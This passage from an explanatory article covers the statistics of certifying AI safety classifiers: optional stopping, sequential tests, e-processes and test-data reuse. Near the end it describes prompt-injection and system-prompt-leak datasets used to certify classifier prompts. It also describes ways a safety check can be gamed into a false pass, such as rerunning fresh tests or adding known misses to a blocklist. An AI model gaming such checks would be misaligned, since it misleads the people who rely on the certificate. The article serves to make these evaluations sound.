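### Starting again with fresh cases

A developer can also fail a test, repair the classifier and run the test again on 299 new cases. Suppose none of the repairs works and the miss rate stays at 1 percent. Each attempt has a 4.95 percent chance of a clean run, so the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9505^10, or about 40 percent. After 14 attempts, it is more than 50 percent.

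Repeating the test is worse than extending it. Six separate attempts produce a false certificate 26 percent of the time, compared with 12.8 percent for the six looks in the table, because starting again discards the earlier misses, which still count when a test is extended.

The developer can reasonably argue that the earlier misses belong to an earlier classifier. If the repairs changed it, those misses are weak evidence about the new version, and the new test is valid by itself. Retesting on the same cases would not be valid, because the developer may have fitted the repair to them. But even with new cases, the 5 percent limit applies to each attempt and not to the series. A customer who sees only the tenth result can't tell a successful repair from a lucky draw, so the developer should report how many attempts there were.

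Someone who changes nothing and restarts the count after every miss has no such defence. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1 percent takes about 1,900 cases on average to produce 299 in a row without a miss. One with a rate of 2 percent takes about 21,000, which is still feasible if a program generates and labels the test items.

### The observed rate is too low as well

If the number of cases is fixed, the observed miss rate is right on average, because lucky and unlucky tests balance out. If testers stop when the results look good, the observed rate is too low on average, because they stop after a lucky run but keep testing after an unlucky one.

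In the three-look plan, the average observed rate over all runs, including the failures, falls slightly to 0.97 percent. Among the runs that pass, it is only 0.12 percent, about an eighth of the true rate. Part of that gap comes from counting only passes, since even a fixed test of 628 cases has an average observed rate of 0.27 percent when it passes. Early stopping lowers the figure further because it ends the test after a lucky start, before more cases can raise the rate. If the tester with no misses in 299 cases had gone on to 628, the extra cases would have added 3.3 misses on average and raised the observed rate to about 0.5 percent.

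Judith ter Schure describes a similar problem, which she calls accumulation bias, when researchers combine the results of several studies. Early results influence whether anyone runs another study, so the number of studies is related to their results, which biases the combined estimate.

### Should the stopping rule matter?

Some statisticians reject the idea that a tester's plans can change what the data mean. Suppose three testers each report one miss in 473 cases. The first fixed 473 in advance. The second was following the three-look plan. The third had decided to test until the first miss, which came on the last case. The probabilities of their results, as functions of the unknown miss rate p, are:

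- fixed number: 473 × p(1 − p)^472
- three looks: 299 × p(1 − p)^472
- until the first miss: p(1 − p)^472

These functions, called likelihoods, differ only by a constant factor, so the ratio of the likelihoods of any two values of p is the same for all three testers. According to the likelihood principle, the likelihood contains all the evidence the data provide about p, and constant factors don't matter, so all three should draw the same conclusion.

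Error rates lead to different conclusions for the first and third testers. The first tester's count follows the binomial distribution, and the 95 percent upper bound is just under 1 percent. The third tester's sample size follows a negative binomial distribution, which describes the number of cases needed to reach a given number of misses. A classifier with a 1 percent miss rate would get through 472 cases before its first miss only 0.9 percent of the time, and the upper bound is 0.63 percent. *The likelihood principle* uses a coin example from Lindley and Phillips (1976), with 9 heads and 3 tails. If the plan was to toss the coin 12 times, a fair coin would give at least 9 heads 7.3 percent of the time. If the plan was to stop at the third tail, it would do so 3.3 percent of the time, so the same tosses are significant at the 5 percent level only under the second plan.

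Bayesian inference follows the likelihood principle. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product so that the probabilities add up to one, which cancels any constant factor in the likelihood. With a prior that makes all miss rates equally likely, each of the three testers gets a 95.1 percent probability that the miss rate is below 1 percent.

With a good prior, this matters in practice. In the earlier example, the company's good candidates miss 0.1 percent of harmful items and its bad ones miss 1 percent. The table gives the probability that a classifier is good after each kind of pass.

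| Result | If half the candidates are good | If one in ten is good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 misses in 299 | 94% | 62% |
| 1 miss in 473 | 88% | 44% |
| 2 misses in 628 | 74% | 24% |

These probabilities are correct whether the tester planned a fixed test or stopped early. They also show, as the 95 percent bound does not, that a pass at the third look is much weaker evidence for a good classifier than a pass at the first. But if a company assumes half its candidates are good when only one in ten is, it will report a 74 percent probability that a classifier is good instead of the correct 24 percent.

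The other side replies that a stopping rule is more than a private intention. *Who is allowed to cheat* (2013), a post on the philosophy of statistics blog Error Statistics, argues that stopping rules make "real alterations to the probative capacity of the test", which show up in its error probabilities. In the running example, the three-look tester certifies a classifier with a 1 percent miss rate almost twice as often as a tester who always stops at 299 cases. A later post on the same blog adds that likelihood ratios measure only how well two hypotheses fit the data relative to each other, not how reliable that comparison is.

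*Stopping rules Bayesian analysis* (2014), a post on Andrew Gelman's blog, instead attributes the trouble to combining Bayesian inference with a decision rule that isn't Bayesian. That is a fair diagnosis, but a certificate with a 5 percent limit on false certification is such a rule, and a developer who promises that limit has to keep it whichever theory of evidence is correct.

The Bayesian argument for ignoring the stopping rule also has conditions, which de Heide and Grünwald (2017) set out in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. They agree that the stopping rule makes no difference to someone who believes the prior enough to bet on it. But in practice most Bayesians use default priors, chosen for convenience or good mathematical properties. In one simulation, they drew data from a fixed, plausible effect instead of from the prior. With a fixed sample size, the calculated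 odds between the two hypotheses were still roughly right. When they stopped as soon as the odds reached 10 to 1, or at 25 observations, the calculated odds at early stops were on average well above the true ones. They conclude that optional stopping makes the answer more sensitive to the choice of prior, even for someone who believes it.

Some default priors depend on the stopping rule. The Jeffreys prior has its familiar beta form only if the number of cases is fixed. For a tester who stops at the first miss, Jeffreys' method gives a different prior, whose total probability is infinite. After one miss in 473 cases, the 95 percent upper bound is 0.82 percent with the first prior and 0.63 percent with the second, so the bound still depends on the stopping rule. The fixed-size prior also implies odd beliefs. De Heide and Grünwald calculate that someone who believed it should accept a bet that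 wins 11 cents if the rate is within 1 percentage point of 0 or 100 percent and loses a dollar if it is between 49 and 51 percent. They proposed this bet to several Bayesians who use the prior, and most declined.

### Stopping rules that do no harm

A tester can safely stop for reasons unrelated to the results. If a budget agreed beforehand runs out after 350 cases, the tester can treat 350 as the fixed number, and if there were no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 0.85 percent. The same is true of a deadline. But if a manager extends the budget after a near failure, the tester can't treat the new total as fixed, because the size of the test then depends on the results.

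Stopping early to fail a classifier is also safe. In a test that allows no misses, a classifier can't be certified after its first miss, so the tester can stop there. *Sequential Analysis* calls this curtailment. It cuts the average length of the 299-case test to 95 cases for a classifier that misses 1 percent and to 20 for one that misses 5 percent. However, the failure must be final, and the tester shouldn't quote the observed miss rate as an estimate. For the 1 percent classifier, that rate would average about 4.6 percent, because stopping on a miss biases it upward.

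When misses are rare, stopping once an estimate is precise enough favors runs without misses, even though the rule looks neutral. After such a run, the lower end of the confidence interval is zero, so the interval's width equals its upper limit. A tester who stops when the interval is narrower than 1 percentage point therefore stops as soon as the upper limit drops below 1 percent, whereas a single miss would have kept the test going.

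Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, presents software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops a model evaluation once its estimate is precise enough, and warns that such rules can end a test before a rare event has appeared. When the estimated success rate is below 1 percent, the software multiplies the width of the interval around the estimate by five before comparing it with the stopping threshold. This makes a premature stop less likely, but it doesn't limit the chance of false certification to 5 percent. The paper's main experiment saved between 57 and 97 percent of the planned trials, in settings where the lowest success rate was about 5 percent.

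## Tests that may be stopped at any time

A tester can check the results after every case and still keep the chance of false certification within 5 percent, but only by using a score that accounts for repeated checks. The ordinary bound does not account for them, so checking repeatedly makes it invalid. The oldest method that uses a suitable score dates from the 1940s and grew out of industrial quality control.

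### Wald's test

Wald (1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. The tester chooses two miss rates beforehand, one that should fail and one that should pass. In the running example, these could be the 1 percent target and 0.2 percent. The tester also chooses how often each wrong decision may happen. Wald left these two risks to the investigator's judgement in a companion paper, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*. The running example uses 5 percent for both.

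After each case, the tester computes a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the results so far if the miss rate were 0.2 percent, divided by their probability if it were 1 percent. For k misses in n cases, it is

(0.998/0.99)^(n − k) × (0.002/0.01)^k

Each catch therefore multiplies the ratio by about 1.008 and each miss divides it by five, so it takes about 200 catches to offset one miss.

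Let β be the allowed chance of failing a classifier that misses 0.2 percent. Wald's upper limit is (1 − β)/α, or 19, and the lower limit is β/(1 − α), or 1/19. There are three possible outcomes after each case:

- The ratio is 19 or more, and the classifier passes.
- The ratio is 1/19 or less, and the classifier fails.
- The ratio lies between the limits, and the tester runs another case.

A classifier passes after 366 cases with no misses, 567 with one miss or 768 with two misses. It fails if its second miss comes within the first 36 cases, its third within the first 237 or its fourth within the first 438.

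Wald estimated the average length of the test from the logarithm of the ratio. If the true miss rate is 0.2 percent, the logarithm ends near 2.94 in 95 percent of tests and near −2.94 in the other 5 percent, for an average of 2.65. Each case adds 0.0048 on average, so the test needs about 550 cases on average. The smallest fixed-length test with the same two error limits has 913 cases and allows four misses. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that if the true miss rate is one of the two chosen in advance, no test with the same error rates needs fewer cases on average.

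The approximation assumes that the ratio stops exactly at a limit, but a single miss can take it well below the lower limit. Following every possible path of the ratio gives more accurate figures.

| True miss rate | Chance of passing | Average number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 97% | about 570 |
| 0.5% | 54% | about 800 |
| 1% | 5.1% | about 400 |

The chance of false certification is slightly above 5 percent, because Wald's limits are approximate too. Raising the upper limit from 19 to 20 brings the chance down to 5 percent or less. A classifier whose miss rate lies between the two chosen rates takes longest to test, and the test has no maximum number of cases.

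### Betting against the target

Wald's ratio equals the money of a gambler who starts with one unit, bets against the hypothesis that the miss rate is 1 percent or more, and reinvests everything after each case. If the gambler bets on a miss rate of 0.2 percent, each catch multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99 and each miss by 0.2. The tester certifies the classifier once the money reaches 1/α, which is 20. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) builds a general theory of testing on this betting idea.

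Certification takes 373 cases if the classifier misses none, 574 if it misses one and 775 if it misses two. The corresponding fixed-size tests take 299, 473 and 628, so a test that may be stopped at any time needs 21 to 25 percent more cases.

The game is fair if the classifier misses exactly 1 percent of harmful items. The gambler's money is then multiplied, on average, by

0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.998 + 0.002 = 1

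The average factor is 0.992 at a miss rate of 2 percent and falls further as the miss rate rises, so the gambler can't expect to profit from any classifier that should fail. This kind of running score is called an e-process. If the hypothesis is true, its average value is at most 1 no matter when the tester stops.

The 5 percent limit holds because no bet has a positive expected profit when the classifier should fail. Suppose the gambler bets on such a classifier and stops on reaching 20 units or after a fixed maximum number of cases, whichever comes first. The gambler then ends with at most 1 unit on average. Let q be the chance of reaching 20. Those runs contribute at least 20q to the average, and the others can't contribute less than zero because the gambler never goes into debt. So 20q is at most 1, and q is at most 5 percent. This is true however large the maximum is, so the limit also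 covers a tester who sets no maximum.

This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939 and called the theorem of gamblers' ruin. As Ramdas and colleagues explain, the bound is slightly loose because the money usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. In the running example, each catch adds less than 1 percent, so the jump is tiny, and a classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent would eventually pass 4.97 percent of the time. The gap between the bound and the actual error rate can be much larger in practice. In Patra and Jha's simulated study with 100 looks, an e-value procedure gave only 2.2 percent false positives, compared with 37.6 percent for the uncorrected test.

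Wald's original test has a stopping rule set in advance. With an e-process, the tester can stop for any reason, resume later or pass the work to someone else. For example, 200 cases without a miss give a score of 5.0. If a second team then runs 200 fresh cases on the same classifier without a miss, its score is also 5.0, and the product of the two scores is 25, which is enough to certify. A tester who has to stop early can report the current score. After 299 cases without a miss, the score is 11.1, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.09 that remains valid however often the tester checks the results.

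The tester has to choose each bet before seeing that case's result. Discarding a low score and starting again at 1 breaks the guarantee, just as restarting a fixed test does.

### Choosing the bet

Any bet that is fair or unfavourable at every miss rate of 1 percent or more keeps the chance of false certification to at most 5 percent, but the choice of bet affects how soon a good classifier passes. The table shows the number of cases needed to reach 20 with different bets.

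| Bet | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of 0% | 299 | never | never |
| Miss rate of 0.1% | 332 | 587 | 842 |
| Miss rate of 0.2% | 373 | 574 | 775 |
| Miss rate of 0.5% | 595 | 734 | 872 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1% | 449 | 683 | 882 |
| Separate fixed tests, for comparison | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Betting on a miss rate of zero brings the number of cases needed back to 299. Each catch multiplies the money by 1/0.99, so the calculation matches that of the fixed test that allows no misses. But the first miss multiplies the money by zero, and later catches can't restore it. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and insist on avoiding it. A developer can reasonably choose this bet if one miss would end the test anyway.

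If the tester knows the classifier's true miss rate, the best bet is on that rate, because it makes the logarithm of the money grow fastest. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, show that the average number of cases is then roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth per case. For a classifier that misses 0.2 percent, this is 2.996/0.0048, or about 620. One that misses 0.5 percent needs about 1,940 cases on average even with the best bet, because 0.5 percent is hard to distinguish from 1 percent. The fixed test that passes such a classifier 80 percent of the time needs almost exactly as many cases.

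A bad guess can add many cases to the test. If the true rate is 0.5 percent and the tester bets on 0.2 percent, the money has almost no tendency to grow. Testers who can't guess the rate can divide the initial stake among several bets and add up the winnings (the last kind of bet in the table). Putting half the stake on zero and half on 0.2 percent requires 326 cases if there are no misses and 660 if there is one. Testers can also revise the bet as results arrive, as long as each bet uses only earlier cases.

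### Bounds that hold after every case

An e-process against the 1 percent target tests only whether the miss rate is below 1 percent. A developer who also wants an upper bound to report at any time can use a confidence sequence, which gives a bound after each case. There is a 95 percent probability that all of these bounds are correct. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

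Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct such sequences by playing a betting game against each candidate miss rate at the same time. Each game starts with one unit of money, and the tester rules out a candidate when the money in its game reaches 20 units. The game against the true miss rate is fair, so its money reaches 20 units in at most 5 percent of tests. The upper bound is the largest rate not ruled out.

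Suppose the gambler always bets on a fifth of the candidate rate, as in the bet on 0.2 percent against 1 percent. After n cases without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 3.74/n, compared with 3/n for a test whose size is fixed in advance. The bound is 1.24 percent after 299 cases and reaches 1 percent at 373.

In long tests, the bound from this simple version settles near twice the true miss rate instead of approaching the rate itself. In the games against candidate rates below that level, the money eventually dwindles, because each miss loses more than the catches between misses usually win back. Howard and colleagues describe the same problem in confidence sequences based on Wald's test, whose width never shrinks to zero. They fix it by mixing many bets. Their intervals are less than twice as wide as ordinary fixed-sample ones over a very large range of sample sizes. The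 extra width still matters, because halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many cases.

A guarantee that the bounds are correct at whatever case the tester stops is equivalent to a guarantee that they are correct at every case. The lecture notes *L14 Confidence sequence* give a short proof. If the bounds had more than a 5 percent chance of being wrong at some point, a tester could stop at the first wrong one and would be wrong more than 5 percent of the time.

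Confidence sequences also work for graded results, such as a harm score between 0 and 1. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (Chugg and Ramdas, 2025) gives a formula for bounded data that adapts to how much the scores vary. In their experiments, with samples of up to about a million, it was the tightest closed formula they had found for tracking an average that changes over time. A count of misses doesn't need this formula, because the betting calculation is already exact for yes-or-no results.

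### A few planned looks

In clinical trials, investigators usually plan a few interim looks instead and divide the 5 percent allowance among them. In 1977, Pocock proposed using the same significance level at every look. In 1979, O'Brien and Fleming proposed making early looks very strict, which leaves most of the allowance for the last one.

Both approaches can correct the earlier three-look plan, whose looks at 299, 473 and 628 cases gave a 9.3 percent chance of false certification. With Pocock's approach, each look uses a level of about 2.6 percent, and the looks move to 365, 553 and 717 cases. A classifier with a miss rate of exactly 1 percent then passes 2.55 percent of the time at the first look, 1.42 percent at the second and 1.02 percent at the third, for a total of just under 5 percent.

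A design in O'Brien and Fleming's style could use levels of 1, 2 and 4.6 percent, with looks at 459, 581 and 640 cases. The longest test is then only 12 cases longer than the fixed test of 628, but even an excellent classifier cannot pass before case 459.

### What each method costs

The table compares the methods for a classifier that misses 0.2 percent. The averages assume the tester stops as soon as the classifier can no longer pass.

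| Method | Earliest pass | Longest test | Average cases | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test, two misses allowed | 628 | 628 | 603 | 87% |
| Three looks, O'Brien–Fleming style | 459 | 640 | 525 | 87% |
| Three looks, Pocock style | 365 | 717 | 470 | 85% |
| Fixed test, four misses allowed | 913 | 913 | 906 | 96% |
| Wald's test | 366 | no limit | 570 | 97% |
| E-process, at most 1,378 cases | 373 | 1,378 | 600 | 96% |
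| E-process, no maximum | 373 | no limit | 620 | 100% |

The Pocock-style plan, which uses planned looks, needs on average over a fifth fewer cases than the fixed test that allows two misses, but its power is two percentage points lower. The tester has to fix the dates of the looks and the pass marks in advance, and an unplanned extension after the third look would break the guarantee.

For Wald's test, the tester fixes the two miss rates and the two limits in advance. Changing the 0.2 percent after seeing the results makes it a different test. An e-process requires only a betting rule fixed in advance, and the rule can make later bets depend on earlier results. The tester doesn't need a maximum number of cases, a schedule or a reason for stopping. But the e-process in the table can only certify a classifier or leave the question open, so the tester has to decide when to give up.

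At a 96 percent chance of passing, the e-process uses about a third fewer cases on average than the fixed test, but its longest run uses 1.5 times as many cases as the fixed test. A developer who can always get more cases will care mostly about the average, while one who has to commission all the harmful items at the start will care about the maximum.

### Uses in AI evaluation

Several AI papers from 2026 use these methods, though often for questions with much less demanding targets than a 1 percent miss rate.

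In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) use likelihood-ratio bets to look for groups of inputs on which a system performs badly. The auditor may choose cases based on earlier results. The researchers sometimes needed only 20 observations to reach a conclusion. A test can be this short when it is meant to detect frequent failures. In the running example, a gambler bets that the miss rate is 5 percent, against the hypothesis that it is at most 1 percent. The gambler's wealth reaches 20 if three of the first 47 cases are misses. A few dozen cases can therefore be enough to show that a classifier is bad, but certifying a miss rate below 1 percent takes at least 299.

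*CELEUS* (2026) estimates a language model's average performance on a fixed pool of test items. It first predicts the result for every item, then selects the items whose results seem most informative and corrects the predictions as the true results come in. Because it doesn't select items uniformly, it divides each correction by the probability of having picked that item, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The method reached its target precision with 54 to 62 percent fewer evaluated items than the comparison methods. Predictions from small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters accounted for part of the saving, between 10 and 23 percent, when the models under test were much larger.

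These savings don't carry over to a 1 percent target. *CELEUS* adds a margin for the difference between the pool and the population it came from, which depends only on the pool's size. If half of the 5 percent allowance goes to this step, a pool of 10,000 items adds about 1.5 percentage points, so even a classifier with no misses in the pool would fail. The pool would need more than 21,900 items to bring the margin alone below 1 percent, while a direct binomial test needs only 299 random items.

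*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) has the same difficulty. The method repeatedly samples a model's answers to one question until it can conclude that the rate of invalid answers is acceptably low or too high, or until the budget runs out. It reports the last case as undecided rather than as a failure, which is sensible for a sequential test. But its confidence sequence uses Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much random variation as a rate of 50 percent would produce. At a target of 1 percent and an error allowance of 5 percent, the formula requires about 32,300 answers without a violation, while the bet on 0.2 percent requires 373. Both methods let the tester stop at any time, so nearly all of the difference comes from using a bound that ignores how rare the failures are.

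Other work applies e-processes while a system is running. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses them to set how confident a language model must be before it may act on its answer. Each candidate confidence threshold has a score that rises after a correct action, falls after an error and stays the same when the model abstains. For a 1 percent error target, one choice of stake gives the factors in the running example, 1.008 and 0.2. The paper proves a limit on false certification, assuming that once a threshold is safe, it stays safe within each period of operation. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) uses e-processes to decide when a system that repeatedly writes and checks answers may release one. It also proves that releasing an answer as soon as an ordinary significance measure looks good enough doesn't keep the error rate within its limit.

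Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, show how easily a tester can lose Wald's guarantee. They sample answers to a question until one is clearly the most common. Their first version used Wald's test and worked well in practice, but it lost the guarantee because it estimated the two rates from the same answers it was testing and changed the hypothesis whenever a different answer took the lead. Their second version runs a separate e-process for each answer and divides the error allowance among them. On a set of mathematics problems, with a small model and a limit of 512 samples per problem, accuracy was 8.2 percentage points higher than with the usual method of picking the best-scored sample, and the budget was 61.7 percent smaller. The guarantee covers only whether an answer is the model's most common one, so a model that is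 consistently wrong gets its wrong answer certified quickly.

### When a fixed test is the better choice

In *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) object that e-processes waste data. In their main example, a fixed test has a 90 percent chance of detecting a real effect, while an e-process with slightly more data has only a 44 percent chance. They write that existing methods often need almost twice the sample to match a fixed test.

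Much of the loss in that example seems to come from the choice of bet. A likelihood-ratio bet on the true effect would have detected it nearly 80 percent of the time with the same data. The loss is also smaller when misses are rare. Suppose a developer has 600 harmful items and a classifier with a miss rate of 0.1 percent. The fixed test of 473 cases with one miss allowed passes the classifier 92 percent of the time. The e-process that bets on a miss rate of 0.2 percent, stopped at 600 cases, passes it 90 percent of the time. For a classifier with a miss rate of 0.2 percent, the figures are 76 and 71 percent.

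Holmes and Walker propose an alternative that keeps the fixed test and predicts its result. After each case, the tester assumes that the hypothesis under test is true and calculates the probability that the completed test would still reject it. If that probability is high enough, the tester stops. The final test is slightly stricter to compensate for the repeated checks. In their examples, the method needs at most about 2 percent more cases than the fixed test to match its power, and uses around 20 to 25 percent fewer on average when there is a real effect.

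The reduction in cases is smaller in the running example. With their default settings, the fixed test that allows four misses would grow from 913 cases to about 920, and a classifier with no misses would pass after about 720, compared with 373 for the e-process. Their method is slow because it predicts the remaining results as if the classifier missed 1 percent of cases, so several more misses seem likely until the test is nearly over. A classifier that misses 0.2 percent would need about 800 cases on average, compared with about 600 for the e-process. Their method also needs a maximum number of cases fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover testing that continues past the planned end.

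The objection to using an e-process is strongest when stopping early saves nothing. If a developer already has 913 labelled items and can run them all in a few minutes, a fixed test is more likely to pass a good classifier than an e-process limited to the same items. A classifier with a 0.2 percent miss rate has a 96 percent chance of passing the fixed test and an 83 percent chance of passing the e-process. An e-process makes more sense when each case takes hours of an expert's time, or when the developer can't credibly promise an outside customer that nobody looked at the results before deciding to stop.

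## Using the same test cases to tune, repair or choose a classifier

In optional stopping, the number of test cases changes while the classifier stays the same, but developers often change the classifier in response to results on one fixed set of test cases. A sequential test doesn't correct for this, because it limits the chance of falsely certifying one given classifier, not one selected as the best or latest of many.

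### Choosing, repairing and rewriting

Suppose a developer has 20 candidate classifiers, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1 percent, and runs them all on the same 299 cases. Each has a 4.95 percent chance of missing none. If the candidates' misses are unrelated, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one candidate misses none, and a developer who reports only that candidate's result has a false certificate. If all 20 miss the same items, that chance stays at 4.95 percent. Real candidates usually share much of their design, so their chance is in between.

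Repairing the misses and rerunning the same cases is worse. A classifier with a 5 percent miss rate misses about 15 of 299 cases. If the developer adds those 15 texts to a blocklist, the next run has no misses and the upper bound is just under 1 percent, although the true miss rate is still about 5 percent. This happens every time, and a larger test doesn't prevent it. Most real repairs also catch some items that resemble the known misses, but the rerun can't show how many, because a repair that only memorises the old misses gets the same result.

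A developer can also rewrite a classifier after seeing only its score. This is especially easy if the classifier is a general language model with written instructions, because changing it takes a few minutes of editing. In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), for example, OpenAI released safety policies written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that anyone can download.

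Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much reusing test items inflates a score. Language models rewrote their own instructions for ordinary tasks, such as sorting banking queries, over up to 20 rounds. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on the same small set of items used in every round. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above the accuracy on 600 items that the search never used. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points above. On the banking task with 16 items, the score rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on the unused items fell slightly. The rewriting model saw examples of failures only from a separate pool, so choosing the highest-scoring instructions was enough to cause the gap.

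These gaps are in accuracy, which varies more by chance than a miss rate near 1 percent, so their size doesn't apply to a safety classifier. But an error of even one percentage point would be as large as the target miss rate in the running example.

### Correcting for 20 candidates

If the developer chooses all 20 candidates before seeing any results, the Bonferroni correction solves the problem by dividing the 5 percent allowance by 20, which holds each candidate to a 0.25 percent chance of false certification. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so the chance that at least one bad candidate passes is at most 20 × 0.25 percent, or 5 percent, however much the candidates' misses overlap.

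With m candidates, the zero-miss formula becomes

n ≥ ln(m/α) / −ln(1 − p*)

For 20 candidates, the right-hand side is 5.99146/0.0100503, or 596.1, so the test needs 597 cases instead of 299.

| Candidates fixed beforehand | Cases without a miss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 2 | 368 |
| 10 | 528 |
| 20 | 597 |
| 100 | 757 |
| 1,000 | 986 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,673 |

The number of test cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Doubling the number of candidates adds 69 cases, and multiplying it by ten adds 229. The limit covers all the candidates at once, so the developer can deploy any that passes, such as the one that blocks the least harmless traffic. The number of candidates has to include every one that ran on the test cases, even those the developer dropped.

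The correction also makes it harder for a good classifier to pass. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.1 percent has a 55 percent chance of getting through 597 cases without a miss, compared with 74 percent for 299 cases. Allowing one miss requires 818 cases but raises the classifier's chance of passing to 80 percent.

### When scores guide the next version

A Bonferroni correction that divides by 20 fails if the developer writes each candidate in response to earlier scores. Suppose the developer would write version A after a failure and version B after a pass. Only one of them will be written, but the test cases determine which one, so the developer has to count both, along with every candidate that could have followed from either.

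Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, describe these possibilities as a tree that branches at every result. If the developer learns only whether each version passed, T rounds produce 2^T − 1 possible versions, or 1,048,575 for 20 rounds. Dividing the 5 percent by that number gives a valid test. More generally, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that if everything the developer has learned from the test set fits into k bits, that knowledge multiplies the chance of error by at most 2^k.

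The table applies this counting to 20 rounds in the running example.

| What the developer learns each round | Possible versions | Cases without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 597 |
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 20 | 597 |
| Pass or fail, continuing after a pass | 1,048,575 | 1,678 |
| The number of misses, from 0 to 9 or "10 or more" | 6.7 × 10^19 | 4,841 |
| Which items the classifier missed | 2^n after one round | no number is enough |

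A developer who stops at the first pass needs no more test cases than one who fixed all 20 candidates beforehand, provided the developer sets the limit of 20 rounds in advance and learns only that each earlier version failed. Every new version then follows an unbroken series of failures, so there is only one possible version per round.

Once the developer sees which items the classifier missed, each extra test case doubles the number of possible results, while a clean case reduces a bad classifier's chance of passing by only 1 percent. The number of possible results always grows faster than that chance shrinks, so a larger test doesn't help against the list of blocked texts.

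Counting the whole tree is usually too cautious, because it reserves part of the allowance for versions nobody would write. Feng and colleagues, who include staff of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), designed procedures to let makers of medical software update their products without collecting new test data each time. The procedures pass each approved update's error allowance on to later updates and account for successive versions making similar mistakes. In experiments, these procedures approved substantially more good updates than the plain correction did, while limiting the chance of approving any bad one.

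### The reusable holdout

A holdout is a set of labelled items that the developer keeps out of training. Dwork and colleagues showed that ordinary reuse of a holdout can overstate a classifier's accuracy, even when the holdout has 10,000 items. They generated random data in which no classifier could be right more than half the time. A simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that best matched the labels in the training data, kept only those that also matched in the holdout, and combined them into one classifier. Its accuracy was over 63 percent on the holdout, but its true accuracy was 50 percent.

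Their remedy is to let the analyst query the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. For each question, such as a classifier's error rate, it compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the holdout answer with some random noise and counts this toward a fixed limit. It stops answering once it reaches the limit. The analyst can therefore ask a great many questions, as long as few of them expose a difference. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout prevented the false result.

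*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) applies a related idea to machine learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly and begin to fit the data used to score them. The paper's leaderboard also limits what each submission reveals.

Thresholdout is too coarse for a 1 percent target. In the experiment, it treated answers as close if they differed by up to about 4 percentage points. Its proven guarantee requires a holdout of about 113 million items for 20 questions, a budget of one disagreement, a tolerance of 1 percentage point and a 5 percent chance of error. The constants in the proof are loose, and Dwork and colleagues did not intend them for direct use, but a certificate needs a proven limit. Later methods use bounds better suited to small samples.

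### Certifying a classifier made from a prompt

Jawad and colleagues applied both the fixed list of candidates and the reusable holdout to language models that act as classifiers. The model reads a text and answers BLOCK or ALLOW, and only its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, changes. They set a target for the prompt's miss rate and allowed at most a 10 percent chance of certifying a prompt whose miss rate exceeded it.

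They used four datasets. BIPIA contains instructions hidden in outside material that an AI system might read, and Deepset contains direct attempts to override a model's instructions. The other two contain answers that may leak a confidential system prompt or someone's private information. They used 20 percent of each dataset to write prompts, 60 percent to certify them and 20 percent for a final test. The last column below gives the lowest upper bound that any of 20 fixed prompts could reach, which a prompt reaches only if it has no misses.

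| Dataset | Harmful items for writing prompts | For certification | For the final test | Lowest possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 301 | 903 | 294 | 0.6% |
| Deepset | 58 | 149 | 55 | 3.5% |
| Leaked system prompts | 53 | 140 | 52 | 3.7% |
| Private information | 299 | 889 | 306 | 0.6% |

The fixed-pool method, CPS, has an automatic prompt optimizer write 20 prompts from different samples of the training items. For each prompt, it computes a Clopper–Pearson bound on the certification items, with the 10 percent allowance divided by 20. It then picks the prompt that lets through the largest number of harmless items among those whose bound is within the target. The bounds are strict enough that, for a 10 percent target on Deepset, a prompt could miss at most 5 of the 149 certification items, an observed rate of 3.4 percent.

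The adaptive method, CRISP, starts from one simple prompt and runs for 20 rounds, with up to two rewrites in each. One rewrite is meant to make the best certified prompt block fewer harmless items. The other is meant to make an uncertified prompt with few misses catch more harmful items. The language model that rewrites the prompts sees only training examples, never certification items.

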